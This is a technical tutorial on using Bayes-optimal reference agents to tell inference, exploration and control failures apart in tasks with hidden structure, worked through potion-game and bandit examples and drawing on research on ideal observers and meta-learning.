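# Using Bayes-optimal reference agents to find out why an agent fails in tasks with hidden structure

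## Tasks with hidden structure and three ways to fail at them

A Bayes-optimal reference agent is a standard of comparison for agents that must discover a task's rules while performing it. It draws exactly the conclusions that its evidence supports under probability theory, and it collects more evidence only when doing so is expected to raise its score. It therefore achieves the highest average score possible for an agent that isn't told the rules in advance. For artificial tasks, researchers can compute such an agent and compare a trained agent's behaviour with it. The comparison shows how far the trained agent falls short. Combined with further experiments, it can also show why, which is harder to determine because quite different defects can produce the same low score.

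### A game with a hidden rule

In each trial of a simple game, an agent gets a stone worth 1 point and two potions, one red and one green. One potion raises the stone's value to 3 points and the other lowers it to −1, but they look the same except for their colour. The agent may dip the stone in one potion or leave it alone, and then collects the stone's value. An episode consists of ten trials, each with a new stone. The game tosses a coin before each episode to decide which potion is the good one, and this doesn't change during the episode.

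Hidden structure, which many papers call "latent structure", is a rule that the agent cannot see, that changes from episode to episode, and that the agent has to infer from the effects of its actions. In this game, it is which potion is good. The task distribution is the set of possible tasks and their probabilities. Here it contains two tasks, each with probability one half. An agent that knows the game but not the result of the latest coin toss should start with these probabilities as its prior.

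The game is a much simpler version of Alchemy, a 3D video game from DeepMind in which the effects of potions on stones follow a "chemistry" that the game resamples for every episode. Wang, King and colleagues (2021), in *Alchemy*, treat tasks of this kind as a family of partially observable decision problems. A decision problem has states, actions that move the world from one state to another, and rewards. It is partially observable when the agent's observations show only part of the state. Wang and colleagues add a set of parameters, Θ, that determines how states change, what earns reward and what the agent observes. Θ is drawn from a prior distribution once per episode, and in the potion game that draw is a single coin toss.

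### The belief state

To play well, an agent has to keep track of how probable each hidden structure is, given everything it has observed so far. Those probabilities make up its belief state, which statisticians call the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the exact update:

b_t(θ) ∝ p(o_t | θ, a_t, h_{t−1}) · b_{t−1}(θ)

Here θ is one candidate structure, a_t is the action at step t, o_t is the observation that followed it, and h_{t−1} is the history up to that point. The belief before any action, b_0, is the prior. Each update multiplies the old probability of each candidate by the probability that candidate gave to o_t, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

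In the original game, a single dip shows which potion is good. Suppose instead that each potion has its usual effect with probability 0.8 and the opposite effect otherwise. An agent dips a stone in red and the stone gains value. That outcome had probability 0.8 if red is the good potion and 0.2 if green is, so the agent's belief that red is good should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If a second dip in red also produces a gain, the belief rises to about 0.94, and if it produces a loss, the belief returns to 0.5. The right response also depends on the prior. If red were the good potion in nine episodes out of ten, a loss on the first dip in red would lower the belief only from 0.9 to 0.69, and the agent should keep using red.

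The belief state and the visible state (the stones and potions on the table, the number of trials left) are together all that the agent needs in order to choose well. The rest of its history can be thrown away. The reason is that past events bear on future ones only through the hidden structure and through the visible state they left behind, and the belief already contains what they imply about the structure. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, write out the value of a single choice under a prior. With the current belief in the prior's place, it reads:

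value of a = Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_o p(o | θ, a) r(o)

where r(o) is the reward that comes with outcome o. History enters only as the weights b(θ). When more trials follow, the sum has to run over later choices as well, which makes it far more laborious, but the argument carries over, because the next belief depends only on the present belief, the visible state, the action and the new observation. An agent that has seen red succeed once and fail once is in the same position as one that has left two stones alone. There is a proviso. The belief has to cover everything hidden that affects the future, so if the potions also went stale without any visible sign, their freshness would have to be part of θ.

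The Bayes-optimal agent is the agent with the highest expected return when tasks come from the stated prior and the hidden structure is not shown to the agent. As Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, such an agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only the average return and not the spread. If the potion game lasted one trial, dipping the stone would yield 3 or −1 with equal odds, an average of 1, and the Bayes-optimal agent would be indifferent between dipping the stone and leaving it alone. A risk-averse agent would leave it alone. Over ten trials, that caution can lower the agent's return considerably, which then appears as a shortfall in the comparison, even though Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that sensitivity to risk can be an advantage where safety is at stake.

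### Why acting differs from watching

The belief update uses the result of the agent's action as evidence but contains no factor for the choice itself. The agent chose based on what it had seen, so given that history, its choice was equally probable under every candidate structure.

An onlooker, by contrast, can learn from the action itself. Suppose a learner studies recordings of a player who knows which potion is good. When that player reaches for red, the reach is strong evidence that red is good, even before the stone changes. If the learner picks up this correlation and then plays the game itself, it may reach for red by chance, treat its own reach as a sign that red is good, and become confident without any evidence.

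Recordings can also mislead about what the potions do. Suppose some stones have hairline cracks and only uncracked stones ever gain value. The recorded player can see the cracks and habitually uses red on uncracked stones. Red is then associated with gains throughout the recordings, even if it has no effect. An agent that picks bottles without regard to the cracks breaks this link, because it uses red and green on cracked and uncracked stones in the same proportions, so any remaining difference in results is due to the potions. Tasks like the potion game therefore test causal inference, since the agent has to learn what happens if it uses red, which can differ from what usually accompanies the use of red.

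### Meta-training

No fixed habit does well in the potion game. Always using red earns 30 points in half the episodes and loses 10 in the other half, for an average of 10, which is no better than never touching a potion. Training an agent on one fixed rule would only teach it such a habit.

The usual remedy is meta-training, which means training an agent with memory on many tasks from one distribution so that it learns to adapt within an episode. The training algorithm slowly adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network over a very large number of episodes. Within an episode the weights stay fixed, but the agent can change its behaviour because its memory carries forward what has happened so far. Wang and colleagues describe this as inference on two levels, in which a slow process learns what the tasks have in common and a fast one works out the current task. In the potion game, the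 common element is that the two potions always have opposite effects. An agent that has learned this can conclude from a failure with red that green is good, instead of having to test green separately.

Meta-training is meant to maximise a network's average return over tasks from the distribution, and the Bayes-optimal agent is by definition the one that maximises this average. A network that fully maximised it would therefore behave like a Bayes-optimal agent without anyone having programmed Bayes' rule into it. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe Bayes-optimality as the implicit solution of a numerical optimisation problem. Whether a given network reaches that solution, with limited memory and an imperfect training algorithm, has to be tested, and in Alchemy two strong agents did not reach it.

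### Three failures with one score

An agent can fail a task with hidden structure in three ways. An inference failure occurs when the agent has the evidence but does not draw the right conclusion. An exploration failure occurs when it does not take the actions that would produce the evidence it needs. A control failure occurs when it has the right belief but does not choose or carry out the actions that exploit it.

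The original potion game, without the noise, shows how little we can learn from the score about which of these failures has occurred. The averages in the table follow from the rules. An oracle here is a reference agent that knows the hidden structure from the start.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average points per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Uses the good potion in all ten trials | 30 |
| Bayes-optimal agent | Tries one potion in the first trial, then uses the good one | 28 |
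| Exploration failure | Never dips a stone | 10 |
| Inference failure | Dips every stone, but picks the bottle at random whatever the earlier results | 10 |
| Control failure | Identifies the good potion after one dip, but grabs the wrong bottle half of the time | 10 |

The agent that never dips gets no evidence, so its belief stays at one half for the whole episode, even though it might reason flawlessly about any evidence it did get. If it considers only the current trial, it has no reason to dip, because the first dip gains nothing on average. The benefit comes entirely in the nine trials that follow.

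A record of the agent's actions is enough to identify this case, but not to tell the other two apart. The agent that ignores its results and the agent that fumbles both dip each stone in a randomly chosen bottle, so their records are statistically identical. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by giving each agent the correct belief and seeing whether its score rises. The score of the agent that fumbles would stay the same.

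Real agents will rarely fail in only one of these ways, and one failure can cause another. An agent that misreads early results may then test the wrong things, so poor inference can look like poor exploration. Still, there are cases where one failure is fairly clear. Wang and colleagues analysed an agent in Alchemy whose actions revealed enough for an exact Bayesian reasoner to work out the chemistry from the same observations. Yet the agent kept using too many potions and scored poorly. They concluded that it was failing to use information it had uncovered inadvertently.

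### Where the ideal observer comes from

People compared real performers with optimal ones long before meta-training. Wang and colleagues take the name "ideal observer" from perception research, citing the vision scientist Wilson Geisler's 2003 chapter "Ideal Observer Analysis". Geisler's *Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research* (2010) defines the ideal observer as a hypothetical device that performs optimally in a perceptual task given the available information. Kersten and Mamassian's *Ideal Observer Theory* (2009) traces the modern notion to work on signal detection in the 1950s. Its simplest example is a light switch with a high and a low setting, where the observer has to guess the setting from one noisy measurement of brightness. The ideal observer combines the prior probability of each setting with the probability of the measurement under that setting, and gives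 the answer with the lowest expected loss.

A human observer can do no better than the ideal observer on average and usually does worse. Efficiency measures this shortfall. Kersten and Mamassian define it as the number of samples the ideal observer needs divided by the number the tested observer needs for the same performance, so a person who needs 100 samples where the ideal observer needs 20 is 20 percent efficient. The measure is useful because it corrects for the difficulty of the task. A person may do worse on one task than on another because the stimuli contain less information, and Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, explain that the ratio removes this effect from the comparison. Any remaining differences in efficiency must come from processes within the person.

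This work already included something close to the diagnosis of agents. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, divided early vision into stages and computed how well an ideal observer would do with the information available before and after a given stage. The drop in performance is the loss at that stage. He also warned that the calculation may be impossible for most real-world tasks because it depends on prior probabilities that nobody knows, whereas in a laboratory task the experimenter sets them. Reference agents have the same limitation because they require a fully specified task distribution.

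In the light-switch task the observer doesn't choose what evidence to see, so it cannot fail at exploration. In visual search the observer must also decide where to look. Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, had people search for a faint target at one of 85 places in a noisy image. Their ideal searcher updates the probability of every place after each fixation, then moves to the point that gives it the best chance of locating the target correctly on the next look. Two human observers came close to its performance. They far outperformed a simulated searcher that made perfect inferences but looked at random places, so random selection could not account for how people search. People are known to combine information poorly across fixations, but this deficit in inference hardly hurt their performance, because the ideal searcher itself gained little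 in this task from information more than one or two fixations old.

Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016), in *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, more directly separated how people choose evidence from how they use it. Three participants had to judge whether a mostly covered pattern was patchy or stripy. In one condition, small openings appeared wherever they looked, and in others a computer chose the places. Participants judged less accurately when the computer chose at random than when they chose for themselves, and markedly more accurately when it used a near-ideal selection algorithm. After allowing for biased expectations, perceptual noise and inaccurate eye movements, Yang and colleagues estimated that participants were about 70 percent efficient at choosing where to look.

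Their algorithm picks the place with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in posterior entropy. Posterior entropy measures the uncertainty left in a belief b and equals −Σ_θ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), in bits. In the noisy potion game, even odds have an entropy of 1 bit. One dip leaves the odds at 0.8 to 0.2 one way or the other, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the dip gives 0.28 bits of information, while leaving the stone alone gives none.

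For an agent trying to earn points, though, information is useful only if it helps earn them. A glance leaves the picture unchanged, but a dip alters the stone and can lose points, so the most informative action may not be the best one. A dip at even odds yields 0.28 bits in both the first trial and the tenth. The Bayes-optimal agent takes it in the first trial because the information can guide nine later choices. No later choices remain in the tenth, so the agent has no reason to prefer the dip to leaving the stone alone.

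## Computing a Bayes-optimal reference agent

To compute a Bayes-optimal agent for the potion game, we have to calculate how much an early dip helps in later trials, which means working through every choice that could follow.

### Working backwards from the last move

The calculation starts at the end of the episode. With no moves left, the agent can earn nothing more, so every situation has a value of zero. With one move left, the best action is the one with the highest average reward under the current belief. With two left, an action is worth its own average reward plus the average value of the situations it can lead to, and the previous step has already supplied those values. With n moves left, a belief b and a visible state s, the value is

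V_n(b, s) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_o p(o | θ, s, a) [ r(o) + V_{n−1}(b′, s′) ]

Here b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a and observation o, s′ is the new visible state, and V_0 = 0. An agent that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal, and its expected score is the value at the start of the episode.

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace this method to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. It treats the belief as part of the state. The agent doesn't know the rules of the task, but it does know how probable each observation is under its belief and how that observation would change the belief. A task with unknown rules therefore becomes a larger task with known ones. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, developed ways of computing good strategies for such enlarged tasks, which he called Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes.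 (In a Markov decision process, the present state contains everything that matters for the future.)

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus to the reward to make the agent explore. The recursion needs no bonus, because V_{n−1}(b′, s′) already includes the value of information. An informative action leads to beliefs under which the agent will choose better, which raises the average of the later values. Optimal exploration, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, therefore reduces uncertainty only when doing so increases expected future returns.

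### Two pulls and one unknown arm

The smallest interesting case is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. Arm A gives exactly 0.55 points per pull, and the agent knows this. Arm B gives 1 point with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The experimenter draws θ uniformly from 0 to 1 before the episode and doesn't tell the agent its value. The agent has two pulls.

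On the final pull, the agent should take B if the average of its belief about θ exceeds 0.55. Before any evidence, that average is 1/2. If B has paid once, Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by θ and rescales it to the density 2θ, which has an average of 2/3. If B has failed once, the density is 2(1 − θ) and the average is 1/3. The agent should therefore stay with B after a success and switch to A after a failure. Trying B first is worth

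1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 0.55 ≈ 1.108

Pulling A first gives the agent no new information, so it pulls A again, for an expected total reward of 1.10. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls B first, although B's expected reward on that pull is 0.05 lower than A's. Half of the time, the result lets the agent raise its expected reward on the second pull from 0.55 to 2/3. This adds 0.058 on average, slightly more than the 0.05 lost on the first pull.

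An oracle that knows θ takes B whenever θ is above 0.55, which happens with probability 0.45. B's average reward in those cases is 0.775. Otherwise the oracle takes A. Its expected reward is 0.45 · 0.775 + 0.55 · 0.55 ≈ 0.651 per pull, or about 1.303 in total.

*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) defines an agent's regret as the difference between its expected return and that of an oracle, an agent that knows the hidden state. An agent that always takes A has a regret of about 0.203. The Bayes-optimal agent still has a regret of 0.194, so only about 4 percent of the first agent's regret was avoidable. If researchers compared the first agent with the oracle alone, they would blame it for a shortfall that comes almost entirely from not knowing the hidden state. The avoidable share depends heavily on the horizon, the number of moves the agent plans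 for. With three pulls, the expected return is 1.65 for always taking A, 1.725 for the Bayes-optimal agent and 1.954 for the oracle, so about 25 percent of the first agent's regret is avoidable.

### Problems that computers can solve exactly

The belief about arm B is a probability density over θ, but the counts of successes and failures fully describe it. After s successes and f failures, the density is proportional to θ^s (1 − θ)^f, which is a beta distribution with mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Updating a beta distribution on further evidence always gives another beta distribution, and a prior with this property is called conjugate. The counts are sufficient statistics, meaning that they contain everything in the history that bears on θ.

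Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, describes the state of a problem with two unknown arms by four counts, the successes and failures on each arm. Over 70 pulls, the agent can reach about 1.15 million combinations of counts, compared with more than 10^42 distinct histories. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) reports how well the exact optimal policy performs on two such arms for horizons up to 70. Jacko argues that researchers can solve far larger problems than they commonly believe.

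Tracking counts becomes impractical with more arms, since ten arms need twenty counts. The Gittins index avoids this by rating each arm separately. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent option whose payoff is certain. For an untested arm like B, the index is the payoff A would need for the agent to be indifferent between them. The index is 0.5 with one pull left, 5/9 (about 0.556) with two, and 13/22 (about 0.591) with three. It rises because a discovery is worth more when the agent has more time to use it. In the example, A's payoff is 0.55, just below the two-pull index, so the agent tries B.

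With several unknown arms, always pulling the one with the highest index is optimal only under certain conditions. Gittins and Jones proved it for independent priors and geometric discounting, as *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* recounts. Independence means a result on one arm reveals nothing about the others, and geometric discounting means each later reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) adds that the proofs also need an infinite horizon. In its finite counterexample, the index strategy switches to the second arm once a parameter of the problem passes about 0.082, whereas the exact calculation switches at about 0.116. The difference seems to matter little in practice, since the two strategies behaved almost identically in the paper's simulations with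 two arms and short horizons.

The independence condition is a bigger obstacle for tasks with hidden structure. These tasks are interesting because one observation gives information about many actions, a case the theorem does not cover. For example, if a failure with the red potion shows that the green one is good, the two potions cannot be rated correctly in isolation.

If the number of possible structures is finite, a program can list them all and store a probability for each. When the task contains no noise, the program updates its belief by removing every structure that contradicts the latest observation. It then searches over actions and their possible results, updating the belief along each branch. The ideal observer for Alchemy combines an exact belief with a search in this way.

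With only two possible structures, the belief is a single number, so Hirling and colleagues can solve the problem numerically for a range of beliefs. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between two coins. Depending on the hidden state, the first wins with probability 0.7 or 0.3, and the second with probability 0.45 or 0.55. Flipping the first coin is much more informative, so the optimal agent flips it even under some beliefs for which the second coin is slightly more likely to win. The range of such beliefs widens as the effective horizon grows.

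### Why the cost explodes

The number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of independent features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 structures, and thirty give more than a billion. Each update has to go through every structure unless the features allow a shortcut.

The length of the planning horizon is usually a bigger obstacle. If an agent has ten actions with five possible results each, there are 50 ways for one move to turn out, 2,500 for two moves and almost 10^17 for ten. Duff and Barto give this exponential growth as the reason optimal learning is intractable in general. Some branches merge. In the bandit, for example, a success followed by a failure leaves the same counts as a failure followed by a success. But merging helps only if many histories end in the same belief and the same visible state, and few histories do when every action changes the objects on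 the table.

In the code-breaking game Mastermind, computing an exact belief can be much easier than computing an optimal plan. With six colours and seven positions there are 279,936 possible codes, and a computer can easily check them all after each guess to keep its belief exact. But there are also 279,936 possible guesses, so planning just two guesses means considering about 78 billion pairs, even before allowing for the different responses. A reference agent may therefore have an exact belief but still choose its actions by an imperfect method.

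### What the substitutes give up

One remedy is to search only a few moves ahead, take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and search again. Duff and Barto call this a receding-horizon approach. The agent misses any benefit beyond the search depth. Suppose arm A pays 0.58 and the agent has ten pulls. An agent that searches two moves ahead rejects B because 0.58 exceeds B's two-pull index of 0.556, while one that searches three moves ahead tries B. Since pulling A yields no new evidence, the agent with the shorter search repeats the same calculation at each pull and never tries B.

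At the extreme, an agent treats its current average estimates as true and does not plan to learn anything. Duff and Barto note that such an agent may never get the information that would correct a wrong estimate. If A yields an average of 0.55 points, the agent would choose A on every pull, even in an episode of a thousand pulls. Its loss relative to the Bayes-optimal agent is 0.008 points in total over two pulls, but grows to about 0.1 points per pull over long episodes, because the Bayes-optimal agent's average approaches the oracle's 0.651 points per pull.

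Short searches can also choose the wrong test. In an example by Scully and Terenin, an agent has 10 points available and may open either or both of two boxes, losing 1 point for each box it opens. The first box contains 14 points with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 points with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. At the end, the agent keeps only the largest amount it has found, including the original 10. If it could open only one box, it should choose the first, which gives an expected result of 11 points rather than 10.6. A one-step search therefore starts there and earns 11.3 points on average, opening the second box if the first is empty. Starting with the second box earns 11.4, because the agent can still open the safer box if the second is empty. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin point out that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

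A program can also sample possible futures instead of searching all of them. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a method that simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It saves time by not updating the belief within each simulation, and it converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of samples goes to infinity. With finitely many samples, the reference may be suboptimal, so a trained agent could match or even beat it and still fall short of the optimum. This applies to any reference that uses approximate search, because its true expected score is only a lower bound on the optimal score.

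Another substitute ignores reward and always takes the action with the highest expected information gain. In the bandit example, a pull of B at the start yields about 0.28 bits about θ and a pull of A yields none. This agent therefore pulls B twice and earns 1.00 on average, less than the 1.10 earned by never exploring. It is a poor standard for tasks with points, but makes more sense for experiments where the aim is to identify the structure and no test uses more resources than another. Even then, a version that looks only one step ahead can miss an action that reveals nothing itself but makes a revealing test possible later, such as unlocking a cupboard of potions.

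Information-directed sampling balances reward against information by minimising, at each step, the ratio of the reward the agent expects to lose, compared with an oracle, to the information it expects to gain. Hirling and colleagues add a parameter that shifts this balance. Minimising the ratio takes much less computation than a full search, but the original form ignores how many moves remain. On the last pull of the bandit example, A still yields no information, so its ratio is infinite and the rule would sometimes choose B even after B had failed. Hirling and colleagues change the information term to suit rewards with geometric discounting, where there is no last pull.

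### Learned predictors

Enumeration requires a complete list of structures and a rule for the probability of every outcome. A neural network can instead learn from many sample episodes to predict outcomes. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a network can replace the exact calculation of information gain. Like a meta-trained agent, their predictor adapts within an episode without changing its weights. They trained it on episodes with random actions, then used its predictions to reward a second network, the policy, for choosing informative actions.

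If the predictor has learned perfectly, its forecast equals the average of all the candidate structures' forecasts, weighted by the exact belief. But it outputs only the forecast, not the belief, so the information gain has to be computed from predictions alone. Elmoznino and colleagues compared three rewards.

- Surprisal is high when the predictor gave the observation a low probability.
- The description-length reward measures how much better the predictor would have forecast an observation if it had already learned from it.
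- The sum reward, which is new, measures how much worse the predictor's later forecasts become when one observation is hidden from it.

Surprisal is flawed because it counts noise as well as information. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that expected surprisal is the information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the structure. In the noisy potion game, the first dip has two equally likely results, so its expected surprisal is 1 bit. Only 0.28 bits of that is information gain, and the other 0.72 bits are noise. A third bottle that turned stones black or white at random would also produce 1 bit of surprisal on every dip, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

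They also prove more generally that, in tasks where the result of an action depends on the state left by earlier actions, no reward computed from finitely many of these predictions always equals the expected information gain. An observation can improve later predictions because it reveals the rules or merely because it shows the current state, and the predictions don't separate these two effects. This problem disappears if each result depends only on the chosen action and the hidden structure. In such tasks, the sum reward on average underestimates the information gain and the description-length reward overestimates it, but both errors shrink to zero in long episodes.

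The experiments stay within this easier class. In Mastermind, again with seven positions and six colours, the policy had eight guesses. Elmoznino and colleagues held out 10 percent of the codes for evaluation. The score was the true code's probability at the end. A noisy version added one "evil" colour per episode, which never appeared in the code. Wherever a guess contained this colour, the game replaced it with a random colour before computing the response.

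Their Alchemy differs considerably from DeepMind's game. It has 108 kinds of stone and six kinds of potion. At each of five steps, the policy can pick any stone and any potion, so there are 648 possible tests, and changed stones do not carry over to the next step. The score measures how well the predictor forecasts ten further transformations after seeing the five tests, and there are no points to earn. In the noisy version, one kind of stone per episode turns into a random stone.

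Without noise, all three rewards worked well in Mastermind, with similar results whether they came from the trained predictor or from exact enumeration. In noiseless Alchemy, surprisal and the sum reward did best, followed by the description-length reward. With noise, policies trained on surprisal did worse than random choice in both games. The other two rewards still worked well in noisy Mastermind, and the sum reward gave the best result in noisy Alchemy.

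The noisy results are weaker evidence than the noiseless ones because exact enumeration was feasible only without noise. In the noisy games, Elmoznino and colleagues had to score the policies with the trained predictor itself, so a flaw in the predictor could affect both the reward and the score. A third experiment partly addresses this problem, because its task allows an exact Bayesian calculation despite the noise. The policy had to learn an unknown function on a square by measuring it at chosen points, with noisy and nearly noiseless regions arranged in a checkerboard. The exact calculation confirmed the pattern. The sum and description-length rewards did as well as training directly on the validation score, while the policy trained on surprisal was drawn to the noisy regions and did worse than random.

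Learned predictors lack the guarantee that an exact belief provides. Elmoznino and colleagues regard a shift in the data as a primary failure mode, because a predictor that learned from random actions may become unreliable on the more informative episodes that a skilled policy produces. A reference agent would encounter such episodes. A policy trained on information gain in this version of Alchemy is a standard for designing experiments, and it gives little indication of the best score in a game where tests use up stones and potions.

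A network can also learn to maximise reward directly, and on some simple tasks such networks come very close to the Bayes-optimal agent.

### When the agent does not share the assumptions

A Bayes-optimal score is optimal for a specific prior, horizon and objective (expected return), and for an agent that has unlimited computation without penalty. A tested agent that differs in any of these can score lower without making an error.

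A wrong prior can make an agent lose points. Suppose that an agent in the bandit example believes middling values of θ are more common, with density 6θ(1 − θ). One success would raise its estimate for B only from 0.5 to 0.6. Under this prior, trying B first is worth 1.075, so the agent correctly prefers A, which is worth 1.10. On tasks drawn from a flat prior, this choice loses 0.008 points. The agent's inference and planning are flawless, but it is wrong about how often each value of θ occurs. Training on the right distribution, or an accurate description of it, would help the agent where better reasoning would not.

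An agent with the wrong prior can also match the Bayes-optimal score. With the over-optimistic prior 2θ, an agent tries B first, keeps it after a success and drops it after a failure, just as the Bayes-optimal agent does. With the still more optimistic prior 3θ², it would stay with B even after a failure and earn only 1.00. A matching score therefore shows only that any errors in the agent's prior did not change a choice that mattered.

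The horizon needs particular care with reinforcement-learning agents, because training often discounts later rewards. If the second pull's reward is multiplied by γ, trying B is worthwhile only if γ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. For an agent trained with γ = 0.8, taking A is optimal under its training objective. If researchers compare its undiscounted score with an undiscounted reference, they may mistake the effect of discounting for a failure to explore.

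Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe a simple risk-sensitive agent that values an option at its average payoff plus β times the variance. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse. In the bandit example, always taking A has no variance, whereas trying B first has a variance of about 0.42. If we apply the formula to the return of the whole episode, a β of −0.02 is enough to make the agent prefer always taking A. Grau-Moya and colleagues use −1 in their illustration, and they argue that training can produce such attitudes without anyone intending it. For example, an agent can become risk-seeking if something in its training environment anticipates its plans and helps them succeed.

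Ambiguity, unlike risk, arises when an agent does not know the probabilities themselves. Grau-Moya and colleagues model an ambiguity-averse agent as one that holds several priors and judges each option by the prior that makes it look worst. In their example, an agent chooses between a box of marbles whose payoffs are all known and a box that contains some blue marbles with unknown payoffs. An ambiguity-averse agent picks the box with known payoffs. A Bayes-optimal agent with a symmetrical prior over the unknown payoffs is indifferent if both boxes have the same expected payoff.

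As evidence arrives, the beliefs formed from the different priors converge, and the agent's choices approach those of a Bayes-optimal agent. A shortfall caused by ambiguity aversion should therefore shrink over an episode, while one caused by risk aversion may not. This test works only if evidence arrives regardless of what the agent does. In the bandit example, an ambiguity-averse agent may avoid B, learn nothing about it and stay just as averse to it until the episode ends.

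Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that computation takes no time or effort. Trying B is worth only 0.008 points more than taking A twice. If the agent would lose more than that by spending time on the calculation or neglecting another task, a quick rule is the better choice overall. The reference still shows correctly that a higher score was possible, but not that an agent with the same limits could have reached it. To show that, researchers would need a reference with the same memory or search depth as the tested agent.

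### Fitting the agent's own model

We can ask for which task an agent's behaviour would be optimal, instead of judging it by the true task. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) does this for animals, modelling them as acting optimally under possibly incorrect assumptions about the world. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines the problem as finding the most probable internal model behind an agent's recorded actions, without access to the agent's beliefs. This model includes how the agent thinks the world changes and how it values rewards and costs. The method first trains optimal agents for many possible settings of these quantities, then looks for the setting under which the recorded actions are most probable. A 2020 paper of the same title tested the method on a simulated agent with a known internal model and recovered that model.

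This was a favourable test, because the simulated agent was optimal for some set of assumptions. If an agent makes mistakes in its inference, the method may represent them as a strange but coherent prior. Different assumptions can also produce the same actions. When A's payoff is 0.55, an agent that looks only one pull ahead, an agent with the prior 6θ(1 − θ) and a slightly risk-averse agent all take A twice, so more data from this one task cannot distinguish them. Changing A's payoff slightly can, because the agents then make different first choices, as the table shows.

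| Agent | A pays 0.52 | A pays 0.54 | A pays 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal for the flat prior | B | B | B |
| Looks one pull ahead | A | A | A |
| Prior 6θ(1 − θ) | B | A | A |
| Risk-averse, β = −0.02 | B | B | A |

Even this series would hardly distinguish a more risk-averse agent, with β around −0.08, from the agent with the prior 6θ(1 − θ), because both would switch from B to A at almost the same payoff. An experimenter could tell them apart by making A's payoff uncertain too while keeping its average the same. That would make A less attractive to the risk-averse agent without changing the other agent's choices.

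## Trained agents that match the Bayes-optimal agent on simple tasks

Meta-training can produce a near-optimal agent using only a large supply of sample episodes, without a list of hidden structures or a search over future actions. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this should work, beginning with networks that predict but don't act.

### Why training on samples gives Bayesian forecasts

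Suppose a network predicts results in the noisy potion game, where each potion has its usual effect with probability 0.8. The player dips every stone in red, regardless of earlier results. Before each dip, the network outputs a probability that the stone will gain value. Its log-loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual result, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training adjusts its weights to lower the average loss over many episodes, without information about which potion is good.

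In 1,000 such episodes, red is the good potion in about 500, and about 400 of these begin with a gain. Green is good in the other 500, and about 100 of these begin with a gain. So about 500 episodes begin with a gain, and the second dip produces another gain in about 320 + 20 = 340 of them, or 68 percent. A forecast of 0.68 therefore has the lowest average loss after an initial gain, at 0.904 bits, compared with 0.962 bits for a forecast of 0.8 and 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast, because the belief that red is good is 0.8 after one gain, which makes the probability of another gain 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68.

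Among episodes that share a history, the hidden structures already occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit frequencies. Ortega and colleagues call such samples "Bayes-filtered".

The general argument is short. Let π(x) be the probability that the predictor gives to a whole sequence of observations x, which is the product of its forecasts at each step. Its average loss is

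Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log π(x)] = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ)

The two sides are equal because π does not depend on θ, which the predictor cannot see. The right-hand side is the entropy of P plus Σ_x P(x) log [P(x)/π(x)]. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the extra loss from forecasting with π when P is correct. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals P. The entropy is the same for every predictor, so the best one is P itself. Its forecast for the next observation is

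P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

where x_<t stands for everything observed before step t. This is the posterior predictive distribution, in which each candidate structure's forecast counts in proportion to the current belief in that structure.

The network's weights are fixed while it makes these forecasts, so it has to keep sufficient statistics in its memory, such as the numbers of heads and tails for a coin with an unknown bias. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a recurrent network that passes a memory vector from one step to the next, on sequences of ten tosses. When plotted in two dimensions, its memory states formed a grid very similar to the grid of possible head and tail counts.

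The derivation assumes that training finds the predictor with the lowest loss. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", because whether training finds it depends on the network, its memory, the optimiser and the tasks.

### From forecasts to actions

The simplest extension to actions is imitation. During training, an expert who knows the hidden structure gives the best action at each step, and the network learns to predict it. The same derivation applies, so given the evidence so far, the trained network chooses each action with the probability that an informed expert would choose it. This strategy is called Thompson sampling, and it explores because the agent sometimes acts as if a merely possible structure were the true one.

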